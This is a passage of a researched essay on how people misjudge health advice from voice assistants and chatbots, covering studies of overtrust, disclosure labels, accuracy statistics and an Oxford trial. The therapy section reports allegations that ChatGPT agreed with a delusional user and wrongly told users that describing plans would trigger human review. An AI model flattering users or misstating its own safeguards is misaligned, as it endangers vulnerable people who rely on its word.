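Participants trusted Siri most, and Siri's answers led to the largest number of harmful actions, partly because Siri so often gave them something to act on. A slightly higher share of the actions reported for Google Assistant were harmful, 20 out of 57 compared with Siri's 27 out of 100. Alexa rarely produced anything usable, so it had little chance to do harm. Participants said they liked that Siri displayed a transcript of their question and a list of websites to choose from. "It clearly understood everything I was saying," one said. A correct transcript shows that the software recognized the words, but it is weak evidence that the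 answer fits the person's situation.

The researchers then traced 44 of the harmful cases. In the most common pattern, seen in nine cases, the participant left out part of the problem, got a correct answer to the incomplete question and acted on it. People also broke problems into pieces. One participant had to decide whether ginseng was safe to take with Coumadin, a blood thinner. Alexa correctly defined ginseng and then Coumadin, but did not connect the two questions and had no answer to a third request. The participant took the absence of a warning as reassurance and concluded that ginseng was safe.

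In 24 of the 44 cases, though, the participant began with a complete and correct question. One told Siri about a man who had held his chest and fallen down. Siri misheard, so the participant asked what to do if a guy falls down, leaving out the chest pain, and settled on web advice about keeping him still and pressing on any bleeding. Another participant asked how many drinks were all right while taking OxyContin, a strong opioid. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until ten.

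Bickmore and colleagues blamed the user alone in 20 cases, the assistant alone in 13 and both in 11. This seems hard on the users, who can't guard against leaving out a vital fact if they don't know the tool will fail to ask for it. The researchers also conclude that laypeople cannot know in detail what such a system can handle. Nearly all the participants were sure they were talking to a computer, so people can make these mistakes without taking the tool for a person. The participants expected more of the computer, as a 57-year-old woman explained: "I would have thought they would have been able to help."

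The 29% is not an estimate of how often such assistants hurt people at home, because the sample was small, the researchers knowingly wrote problems beyond the assistants' abilities, and the judges assumed the worst. Nobody attempted the same problems unaided or with an ordinary search engine, so the experiment can't show whether the assistants made people's decisions worse. Observing people do a task does record the whole sequence of what they asked, left out, heard back and decided, which people rarely remember accurately enough to report in a survey. Today's chatbots are far less likely to mistake a question about alcohol for a request to set an alarm, but users still leave out information, as the 2024 Oxford study of chatbots found.

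### Where people think the answers come from

Symptom checkers avoid part of this problem by asking the questions themselves. Aboueid, Meyer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 24 students at a university in Ontario for *Young Adults’ Perspectives on the Use of Symptom Checkers*. Each student read a description of someone with scarlet fever, then used either WebMD's symptom checker or Babylon Health's while thinking aloud. One student was glad that the program asked for an exact temperature and other specifics they would not have known to search for.

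Another student never got the chance to mention the red bumps in the description, because the program kept asking about the one symptom that was "bothering me the most". The student noticed this and trusted the program less. A less suspicious person with a real rash could easily conclude that the program hadn't asked about it because the rash didn't matter. A tool that asks questions may therefore strengthen people's belief that it will notice anything important.

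The students had little idea how the programs reached their results. "I don't know how it came to that conclusion," said one, who preferred to read several articles and judge them personally, while admitting that the articles might not be legitimate. Others thought a symptom checker was more accurate than a Google search because it asked for their age and gender. Neither inference is very good. A question about age does not show how the program uses the answer, and people can understand their own reasoning and still reach a wrong diagnosis. Still, most students doubted the programs' accuracy, thought them better for judging urgency than for naming a disease, and preferred to see a doctor or nurse.

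Interviews like these can reveal the reasoning behind a belief, including reasoning that no one would think to list on a questionnaire. But they can't show how common it is, especially with 24 students from one university.

Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reports a poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, that asked people what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it predicts which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct. Bickmore and colleagues likewise found no significant relationship between previous use of voice assistants and success at the tasks in their laboratory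 study.

The 21% who chose the script described an older symptom checker fairly well, so some may have been drawing on what they knew about earlier technology. The database answer isn't entirely wrong, since many chatbots can now search the web before replying. But the model still composes the reply, and it can misreport a page or invent something to fill a gap. A man who thinks "heartburn" came from a medical database might worry that the entry is out of date, but he would see less reason to worry that the program put the answer together from the few details he typed.

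*Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* attributes unrealistic expectations of voice assistants to their design, which lets anyone talk to them with little training but shows the user almost nothing of how they work. This applies at least as well to chatbots. But the poll cannot show whether the belief changes what anyone does. People can be suitably wary of a chatbot's answers while being quite wrong about how it works, or follow bad advice even though they understand next-word prediction.

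### Trust in inaccurate answers

Mistaken ideas about where an answer came from would matter much less if users could recognise a bad answer. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how people without medical training judge answers of differing quality. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

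The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where people ask registered physicians medical questions, and had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying yes, maybe or no. From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They then chose 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers, and ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions with their answers.

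In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the second, people rated the quality of the answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
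| Share rated valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Tendency to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Tendency to seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' on any of these measures. The third experiment randomly labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference.

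One of the questions shows how a doubtful answer can sound careful to a lay reader. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to.

The comparison with doctors is less damning than it looks. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors generally volunteer their answers on such forums and may not have been giving their best. Some of the published examples are clumsy, including one in which the doctor repeats the whole question before replying. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which could explain part of the gap in trust.

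The label "low accuracy" is also loose, since an answer could get it if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and none said "no". These physicians knew that an AI had written the answers. Six others, who did not know who had written each answer, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been no worse than the doctors' own.

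The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title, which is that people who read a single answer about somebody else's problem can't easily tell from its style whether it is right. Shekar and colleagues measured trust and stated intentions, but nobody had to act on an answer. They count the tendency to seek medical attention after a low-accuracy answer as a harm because some of those visits would be unnecessary, but seeing a doctor is also the most likely way to discover that the answer was wrong.

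### What people do with the answers

Researchers have mostly studied what people do with answers about their own health by asking them. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in several countries in May 2024. Of these, 63 had used an LLM chatbot for health information in the year before the survey. Respondents said whether they had cross-checked the information from each source they had used and whether they had followed it.

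| Source | Users in the survey | Cross-checked the information | Followed the information or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| LLM chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% |

Twelve people (19.4%) cross-checked a chatbot's information, and 30 (48.4%) followed it. With a group this small, sampling error alone means the true share of cross-checkers could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 31%, and the share of followers from about 36% to 61%. The respondents also came from a website that pays people to take part in research, so they were probably more at ease with technology than most. It seems fairly safe to conclude that chatbot users checked less often than search engine users, but not to conclude much more about how they compare with users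 of the other sources.

The low rate of checking is also hard to interpret. People may not check an answer because they trust it, or because they have already decided to ignore it, and the published percentages do not show whether the people who followed the advice were the same ones who hadn't checked it. Yun and Bickmore read the two low figures together as caution. Trust ratings don't settle the question, because respondents gave every source, from chatbots to social media, a median of 4 out of 5. The survey recorded what people remembered doing but did not establish whether the advice was right, so its results can't distinguish over-reliance from sensible use.

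Other surveys suggest that many people treat chatbots as an extra source. *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,002 American adults. According to a summary in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, about a third had used an LLM for health questions. Of those, 62% usually went to a search engine first and 14% to an LLM. They found LLMs less useful and less relevant than search engines, but less biased. But a search engine is not always a separate source, because AI summaries appear above many results.

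*Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* (Alzghaibi, 2026) surveyed 475 people in Saudi Arabia with diabetes or hypertension, recruited through WhatsApp and Facebook groups. While 67% were comfortable relying on a chatbot for guidance alongside professional care, only 45% said they trusted the medical information it gave. Using chatbots to supplement professional care seems sensible. However, the questionnaire used the term "AI physician chatbot" throughout for general systems such as ChatGPT, which may have suggested that they have more medical competence than they do.

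In the same survey, 55% said they used the chatbot to verify health information they had seen elsewhere online. This is risky because the chatbot can make the same errors as the posts being checked. Another 41% said it helped them decide when self-care was enough and when they needed a professional. If it wrongly tells someone to stay at home, it may replace an appointment rather than supplement one.

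### Taking a chatbot for a therapist

Users of mental health chatbots can misunderstand what the tool is for, and so overestimate its ability to treat them and underestimate its limits. *Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) applies the term "therapeutic misconception" to this problem. Ethicists first used the term for people in clinical trials who mistake the research for treatment designed around their own needs.

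Even a fluent and sympathetic chatbot does a different job from a therapist. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* notes that AI assistants are meant to provide information and solutions, and companion chatbots to behave like friends. Good therapy relies more on questions that draw out what the client already knows. The paper argues that nobody should present a chatbot character as a therapist, licensed or not. Bélisle-Pipon adds that a therapist validates a client's feelings but challenges distorted thinking, whereas chatbots tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy.

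No one knows how many people have this misconception. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only two articles that mentioned it, and much of the discussion is still theoretical. Chan and Tse (2026), in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists*, asked 69 secondary school students in Hong Kong whether they would open up to an AI therapist. Some showed signs of the misconception, such as expecting more suitable advice from an AI. But only 18 fully supported the idea, while 16 would use an AI therapist only for trivial matters and 28 were opposed, many because a chatbot lacks empathy or might not keep their data private. These students were taking a course on AI and its ethics, so their scepticism may reflect the course more than the views of teenagers who haven't taken one.

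For severe cases, Bélisle-Pipon relies on seven lawsuits that users and families brought against OpenAI in California in 2025. No court had ruled on the allegations when he wrote, and all seven complaints cite an earlier paper of his, so he is not neutral. One lawsuit concerns Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics that could break advanced security systems. Brooks allegedly asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional, and it answered "Not even remotely." If the account is accurate, he sensibly asked for a check on his own thinking, but the chatbot could not provide one because it had only his side of the story and tended to agree with him.

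The way a chatbot talks can lead people to believe that someone is watching. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their advertisements to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Some participants wrongly believed that the rules protecting conversations with a licensed therapist, such as HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, also covered their conversations with the chatbot. The researchers conclude that participants confused human-like empathy with human-like accountability. A therapist's sympathy comes with a licence, a duty of confidentiality and an obligation to act in an emergency, and people can easily assume that a chatbot's does too.

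In a crisis, that assumption can be fatal. Joshua Enneking, aged 26, died by suicide in August 2025. According to the complaint, he had asked ChatGPT what would trigger a review by a human, and it replied that this required imminent and specific plans. He then described his plans in detail, believing this would trigger a safety procedure, but the conversation continued. Bélisle-Pipon writes that OpenAI has since confirmed that users cannot trigger a human review from within ChatGPT, although the chatbot had told another user in distress otherwise.

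Companies monitor some conversations, for purposes and by thresholds that users can't see, so it would be equally wrong to tell users that nobody ever looks. Months before the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI had reportedly banned the suspect's account over violent ideation but chosen not to notify the police. To correct users' mistaken beliefs about monitoring, a notice would have to tell them when a human might read their messages and whether that person would send help.

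## Telling people that a machine is involved

Telling people that a machine is involved corrects one mistake, the belief that a person wrote the words. The man with the tight chest doesn't believe that, because he opened a chatbot on purpose, and hardly anyone in the 2018 study of voice assistants believed it. People can know they are dealing with a machine and still misjudge what it can do or whether anyone is supervising it.

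### Patients and the "virtual assistant"

Ellis, Hamer and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Perceptions of Chatbot Supervision in Health Care Settings*, surveyed 617 people who had exchanged at least three messages with a large health system's chatbot. The chatbot described itself as a "virtual assistant", and nobody operated or monitored it in real time. About two thirds knew that no person was involved in real time. Of the other 209 (34%), only 34 thought they had been writing to a real person, while 101 thought a person was watching over the computer in real time and 74 didn't know.

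About one user in 18 mistook the program for a person, which identity disclosure is meant to prevent. One in six were wrong about whether anyone was supervising the conversation, and the words "virtual assistant" don't correct that mistake. A notice could address both by stating that this is a computer program and that nobody reads the messages as they arrive.

Only a fifth of the people invited took part, and the researchers oversampled ethnic minorities, so these shares are not estimates for all patients. Even so, users with more than a four-year degree had about six times the odds of answering correctly as those with no education beyond high school. When the researchers told the 209 the truth, 24 of them felt tricked.

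### Whether readers can tell for themselves

Disclosure matters more because readers often fail to recognise machine-written advice. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) took ten questions that patients had sent to one clinician and entered them into ChatGPT in January 2023. They showed 392 American adults each question with either the clinician's reply or the chatbot's. Participants knew that five of the ten replies came from each source, and could earn a bonus for identifying the sources correctly. They identified 65.5% of the chatbot's replies and 65.1% of the clinician's, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

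That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the chatbot was several generations behind today's. The researchers also made the test harder by removing two clues, the clinician's typing errors and the chatbot's recommendations to consult a health care provider. But they made it easier than real life by telling participants to look out for AI and paying them for spotting it.

Training and experience of a condition don't seem to help people much in recognising AI-written health advice. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) asked 252 people in the UK to judge whether a person or AI had written replies to three questions about diabetes or back pain. Verified medical professionals on Reddit had written some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an old model, had produced the rest. Half the participants had the condition or lived with someone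 who did. Half received training, which showed them whether their practice guesses were right and pointed out typical signs of AI text, such as needless repetition. Neither experience nor training made a detectable difference, but each person made only three judgements, so the study could have missed a small benefit. The researchers had deleted sentences such as "I am not a doctor" from the AI's replies, and anyone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum can do the same.

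Professionals are little better at recognising AI-written text. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians did about as well as chance when guessing whether psychological advice came from an AI or a person. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which health professionals correctly identified 73% of GPT's messages but attributed half of the real doctors' messages to the software. Patients are therefore unlikely to know that AI was involved in a message from their clinic unless someone tells them.

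### What the label does to trust

The cleanest way to measure a label's effect is to change only the stated author of a text. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) did this in two experiments with 2,280 people. Everyone read the same four exchanges, about stopping smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, with the answers attributed to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or both together. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them.

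Readers rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a doctor, but no harder to understand. In the first experiment, the gap in reliability was 0.28 standard deviations. This means a random reader who saw the doctor's label would give a higher rating than a random reader who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice under the AI label. But they seemed almost as interested in trying the service that had supposedly produced the answers. When the researchers offered a link to it, 18.5% of the AI group saved the link, compared with 19.3% of the doctor group.

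Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found a similar penalty among 1,502 American adults. Participants read conversations in which a licensed nurse, ChatGPT, or an "AI nurse" gave someone advice. The researchers described the AI nurse as custom-trained on medical data. For the two conversations about medical risks, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. The two AI scores did not differ significantly, so participants did not appear to trust the AI more overall when it was presented as a nurse.

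The AI nurse did appeal to people who are sceptical of medicine, such as those who believe they understand their own health better than most doctors do. More sceptical participants thought the AI nurse was more competent, but they did not think the same of ChatGPT. The correlation was weak (0.18) and the analysis was exploratory. If the result holds up, an AI label with a medical title could raise trust among the people least likely to check the answer with a doctor.

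A German experiment found that telling readers ChatGPT had written a text had no significant effect. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 adults a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. About half saw a note below the text identifying its writer as ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, and the others saw no source. Readers rated the text's trustworthiness at an average of 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, and their intention to act on the information was nearly the same in both groups.

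Most readers seem to have missed the note. Of the 383 people who received it, 159 said that the text had named a source, and only 135 (35%) correctly identified the source as AI. König and colleagues also asked everyone to pass the information on in a message to a friend. Only 17 of the 569 usable messages mentioned AI, so even readers who notice a label will probably not mention it when they share the information.

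In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. The patients imagined that they had written to a clinic about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. They then read a reply that either doctors or GPT-3.5 had written. Regardless of who had actually written it, the researchers told the patients that their clinician had, told them that AI had, or said nothing about the author.

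Patients preferred the AI's text by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, and by 0.43 points on how cared for they felt. But the AI label reduced satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the clinician's name, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also varied the true author and the label separately, in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. Participants trusted the LLM's text more than the health professionals', but trusted text labelled as AI-written less than text labelled as human-written.

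### Why the results differ

The German result conflicts with the others less than it seems. König and colleagues compared an AI label with no label, while Reis and colleagues and Landrum and colleagues compared it with the name of a health professional, which probably raises trust by itself. Landrum and colleagues also excluded anyone who could not identify the source, as did Reis and colleagues in their second experiment, so those results describe people who noticed the label. The German study kept everyone, and its best estimate was still a slight loss of trust of 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.28. The upper end of that range equals the effect on reliability in Reis and colleagues' first experiment.

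Even the Germans who noticed the label did not trust the text significantly less. They tended to be more educated and to know more about nutrition, so perhaps they could see for themselves that the text was sound.

The quality of the text can outweigh the label, as it did for Cavalier and colleagues. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a similar result outside health. People chose AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas when they had to pick a source before seeing any advice, but chose the AI's advice for 46.8% when they could read high-quality advice with its source disclosed. Someone's opinion of AI in general is therefore a poor guide to how they will react to a particular answer labeled as AI.

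Three studies found no significant change in the label's effect when the question was more serious. Cavalier and colleagues compared a refill request with a possible cancer, Landrum and colleagues compared a question about eating eggs with one about chest discomfort, and Sun and colleagues compared general questions with those about symptoms or treatment. However, Nov and colleagues' participants said they would trust a chatbot much more with logistical matters such as appointments (3.94 out of 5) than with diagnosis (2.90) or treatment (2.89), which suggests the label could do more damage when the question is serious. All of these participants were reading about imaginary problems, and people might be much more particular about who explains a real scan result.

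Seriousness did affect how Landrum and colleagues' participants judged the advice itself. They found surprising advice less credible than expected advice, by 0.20 points in the egg scenario and 0.48 in the chest discomfort scenario. For chest discomfort, the expected advice was to go to an emergency department. The surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, which was correct because other details in the scenario made a heart attack unlikely. Participants doubted this advice about equally whether it came from the nurse or an AI.

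Saying that a clinician has checked the answer does not reliably restore trust. In a study by Reis and colleagues, readers rated advice from a doctor working with AI no more reliable or empathetic than advice from AI alone. Reis and colleagues also mention another study, in which trust rose when people were assured that humans would make the final decision. Patients may care more about who decides than about who checks the answer, but these experiments did not compare the two assurances directly.

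### The argument for saying nothing

These findings give clinics a reason not to disclose that they use AI. Patients like the same message less once they learn that AI wrote it, and patients who trust advice are more likely to follow it. Disclosure therefore seems to have a drawback and to give patients nothing they can use.

Telling patients that AI wrote a message lowers their satisfaction only slightly. In Cavalier and colleagues' survey, patients were satisfied with 81% of the messages that had no label and 78% of those with an AI label. A clinic can also compare a labeled AI message with a doctor's message that carries the doctor's name. The survey showed no sign that the label's effect depended on who actually wrote the message, so the estimated effects of author and label can be added. AI authorship raised satisfaction by 0.30 points and the AI label lowered it by 0.13, so the labeled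 AI message would score about 0.17 points higher than the doctor's. By this measure, a clinic that switched to AI drafts and told patients would still have more satisfied patients. This assumes that its doctors write about as well as the three who supplied the human replies, and that its software does at least as well as GPT-3.5.

Patients rated messages without a label about the same as messages with the clinician's name, and Cavalier and colleagues think this may be because people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, some of the patients' satisfaction depends on a false belief that the clinic could correct in one line. If higher ratings were enough to justify leaving patients with that belief, they would equally justify putting a doctor's name on a message that no doctor had seen, which hardly anyone would defend. Cavalier and colleagues conclude that health systems should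 disclose that a machine is involved.

The argument is stronger when it is about health rather than satisfaction, because Reis and colleagues found people less willing to follow sound advice when it carried an AI label. But participants only said whether they would follow advice about somebody else's problem, which is weak evidence of what patients would do about their own.

### Marking down good advice and catching bad advice

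A label helps people when it makes them doubt a wrong answer, but most of these experiments cannot detect that benefit because the researchers checked the texts for accuracy beforehand. They had a good ethical reason, which was to avoid circulating bad medical advice, but it means that any drop in ratings was for good advice.

| What the researchers varied | Experiments | What lower trust under an AI label can show |
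|---|---|---|
| The label only, on accurate text | Reis and colleagues; König and colleagues | A penalty on good advice |
| The label, and how surprising the accurate advice was | Landrum and colleagues | Whether the penalty is larger for advice that people don't expect |
| The label and the true author | Cavalier and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | Whether the label or the writing matters more |
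| The label and the accuracy of the advice | Shekar and colleagues | Whether the label reduces trust in wrong answers, right answers or both |

The third experiment by Shekar and colleagues is the only one of these with the right design. Readers trusted the AI's high-accuracy answers significantly less when the label named AI than when it named a doctor, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in low-accuracy answers, so naming AI did not measurably protect them from bad answers. The experiment was small and used a loose definition of low accuracy, so it would be wrong to rely heavily on this result.

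Still, the pattern is plausible, because a label that never varies can help people tell correct information from incorrect only by making them read more carefully. Sun and colleagues found that eye movements differed with the label, which suggests that it changes how people read, though this doesn't necessarily mean they judge the information better.

Newer experiments do include wrong answers. *But it sounded confident* varied the accuracy, tone and disclaimers of a chatbot's medical advice, and found that inaccuracy reduced trust more than anything else. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* randomly assigned people to see correct or incorrect AI health information, with or without parts of the text in bold. It would be simple to add an identity label to either design and to record people's decisions before and after they see the advice.

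### A message drafted by AI and signed by a doctor

California's disclosure law exempts messages that a clinician has reviewed. Suppose a woman writes to her clinic there because she has felt dizzy since starting a new blood pressure tablet. Software drafts a reply, and her doctor corrects the dose, deletes a paragraph and signs the message. The clinic would not have to tell her that software was involved.

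Many people would see no need to tell patients that a machine is involved. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of his doctor's AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me", and compared the doctor to a plumber. An AI developer interviewed for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* compared using AI to a doctor getting help from a book or the internet. The signature supports this view, because it shows who is responsible for the advice the woman receives, and consulting a book would not change that.

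Unlike a book, though, AI can write the letter. Patients in Cavalier and colleagues' survey felt more cared for by the AI's text, and the woman may well take a long, warm message as a sign of how much attention her doctor gave her. She may not think to ask, because, as *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* points out, a patient may never suspect that AI was involved. Another patient in the prostate cancer study wanted to know when AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. Those interviewed for *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* considered openness about AI a minimum condition for its use and also wanted clinicians to keep overseeing it.

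How much the woman needs to know depends partly on how carefully the doctor read the draft. Hatherley discusses automation complacency, the tendency to become less vigilant towards an automated system over time, but replies that experts often make the opposite mistake and reject an algorithm's recommendations. The evidence from clinics is mildly reassuring. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used. They were evidently reading the drafts, but the finding also shows that most were not fit to send unread. Clinicians may edit less as the drafts improve, which would make any remaining error more likely to reach the patient.

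Doctors have their own reason not to tell patients that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. They thought the doctor less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned AI, even for administrative work only. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 points when the AI was administrative, and to about 3.15 when it helped with diagnosis or treatment. A doctor who discloses alone may therefore lose patients to colleagues who use the same software and don't mention it. If the whole health service discloses in the same way, no doctor stands out, which is a good reason to set a policy rather than leave disclosure to each clinician.

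The wording matters too. Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five disclosures, and "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" came first most often. Duke is adopting this disclosure, which was the shortest of the five but is also rather evasive. A spell-checker is an automated tool, so a patient could read the sentence without guessing that software had produced the first draft. The team had written all five disclosures to make patients comfortable with the technology, and asked patients which one they liked but not what they thought it meant.

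A more informative version for the woman with the dizziness might be: "AI software drafted this message. Dr T. checked it against your record and edited it." The second sentence matters most to her because it means a doctor compared the advice with her own case. If the doctor had only glanced at the draft before signing, the clinic could not honestly send that sentence, and she would have good reason to trust the message less.

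## Saying how accurate a tool is

The woman with the dizziness can manage without knowing how often the drafting software goes wrong, because her doctor can vouch for the advice. The man with the tight chest has nobody to vouch for the chatbot, so the closest substitute its maker can offer him is a measured record of its accuracy. But a true figure can still mislead him, because tools with the same accuracy percentage can differ enormously in how safe they are.

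### What has to come with the figure

In the invented performance statement for the man's chatbot, the tool was right about urgency for 80 in every 100 of the 500 adults tested, and nurses were right for 85 in every 100. The statement includes the task, the people tested and the comparison, but the man still doesn't know which mistakes the tool made, who typed in the symptoms, or which version of the software the testers used.

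The kinds of mistakes a tool makes matter most. Suppose 50 of the 500 people needed an ambulance. One tool might miss 5 emergencies and send 95 people to hospital who didn't need to go. Another might miss 40 and send 60 people unnecessarily. Both tools made 100 mistakes, so both makers can advertise 80% accuracy, but nobody should use the second tool, because it missed 40 of the 50 emergencies.

A tool's measured accuracy can depend on who enters the symptoms. A doctor entering a test case knows that an ache in the arm is relevant and includes it, but a patient may leave it out. A test in which doctors entered the symptoms therefore doesn't measure how accurate the tool is when patients use it themselves.

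Makers often release a new version of the software behind a product without changing the product's name. In Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019), David Wong, a lecturer in health AI, said of digital health tools, "You can spin them up and change them very quickly." Critics of chatbots can be as vague about the version as the makers are. The summary line of *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in a test were "highly problematic". Those are brand names, and a brand can cover several models of very different ability at once.

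A fuller statement for the man might read: "In spring 2026, 500 adults with chest pain typed their own symptoms into version 3 of this tool. Fifty of them needed an ambulance, and the tool missed 5 of those. It also told 95 of the 450 who didn't need an ambulance to call one. Nurses who spoke to the same people missed 4 who needed an ambulance and sent 71 who didn't."

That is a lot to read with a tight chest, and it doesn't quite answer his question. The chatbot has just told him he has heartburn, so he needs to know how many of the people it reassures turn out to need an ambulance. In the invented test, the tool reassured 360 people, and 5 of them, about 1 in 70, needed one. That proportion depends on how common emergencies are among the tool's users as well as on the tool itself.

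### Why most alarms can be false

Two measures describe the errors of a tool that looks for a disease. Sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Imagine an app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Of the 1,000 people who use it, 10 have the cancer.

The app flags 9 of the 10 ill people and misses 1. It also flags 10% of the 990 healthy people, which is 99. That makes 108 alarms, and only 9 of them (about 8%) are for people who are ill. In general, the share of flagged people who are ill is

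(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of all users who have the disease. Here that is 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or 0.083. Someone who reads "90% accurate" and then gets an alarm will probably think the chance of cancer is about 90%, which is roughly eleven times too high.

The same app would look very different in a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients have the cancer.

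| Per 1,000 people | General public | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 10 | 300 |
| Ill and flagged | 9 | 270 |
| Healthy and flagged | 99 | 70 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 8% | 79% |
| Ill and cleared | 1 | 30 |
| Share of cleared people who are ill | 0.1% | 4.5% |

A developer who tested the app in the clinic could truthfully report that 79% of its alarms were correct, then sell it to the general public, where only 8% of alarms would be correct. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, because the app gives the right result to 900 of the 1,000 people in both settings. Among the general public, a program that cleared everyone without looking at the photograph would be 99% accurate but would never find a cancer.

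The maker can avoid the problem by telling users what their own result means. If the app flags a mole, the message could read: "About 8 in every 100 people who get this result have skin cancer. See a doctor to find out whether you do." If the app clears the mole, the message could say that about 1 in 900 people with that result has skin cancer. To write these messages, the maker has to know how common skin cancer is among the app's users, and that figure is often a guess. People tend to photograph a mole because it has changed, so users may be at higher risk than the general public.

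### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) compares chatbots working alone with the same chatbots used by ordinary people. In this Oxford study, the chatbots alone named the condition 95% of the time, but people using them made no better decisions than anyone else.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday problems and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions to consider in each scenario. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or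 Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's.

Each person worked through up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group. They chose one of five levels of care (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance) and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

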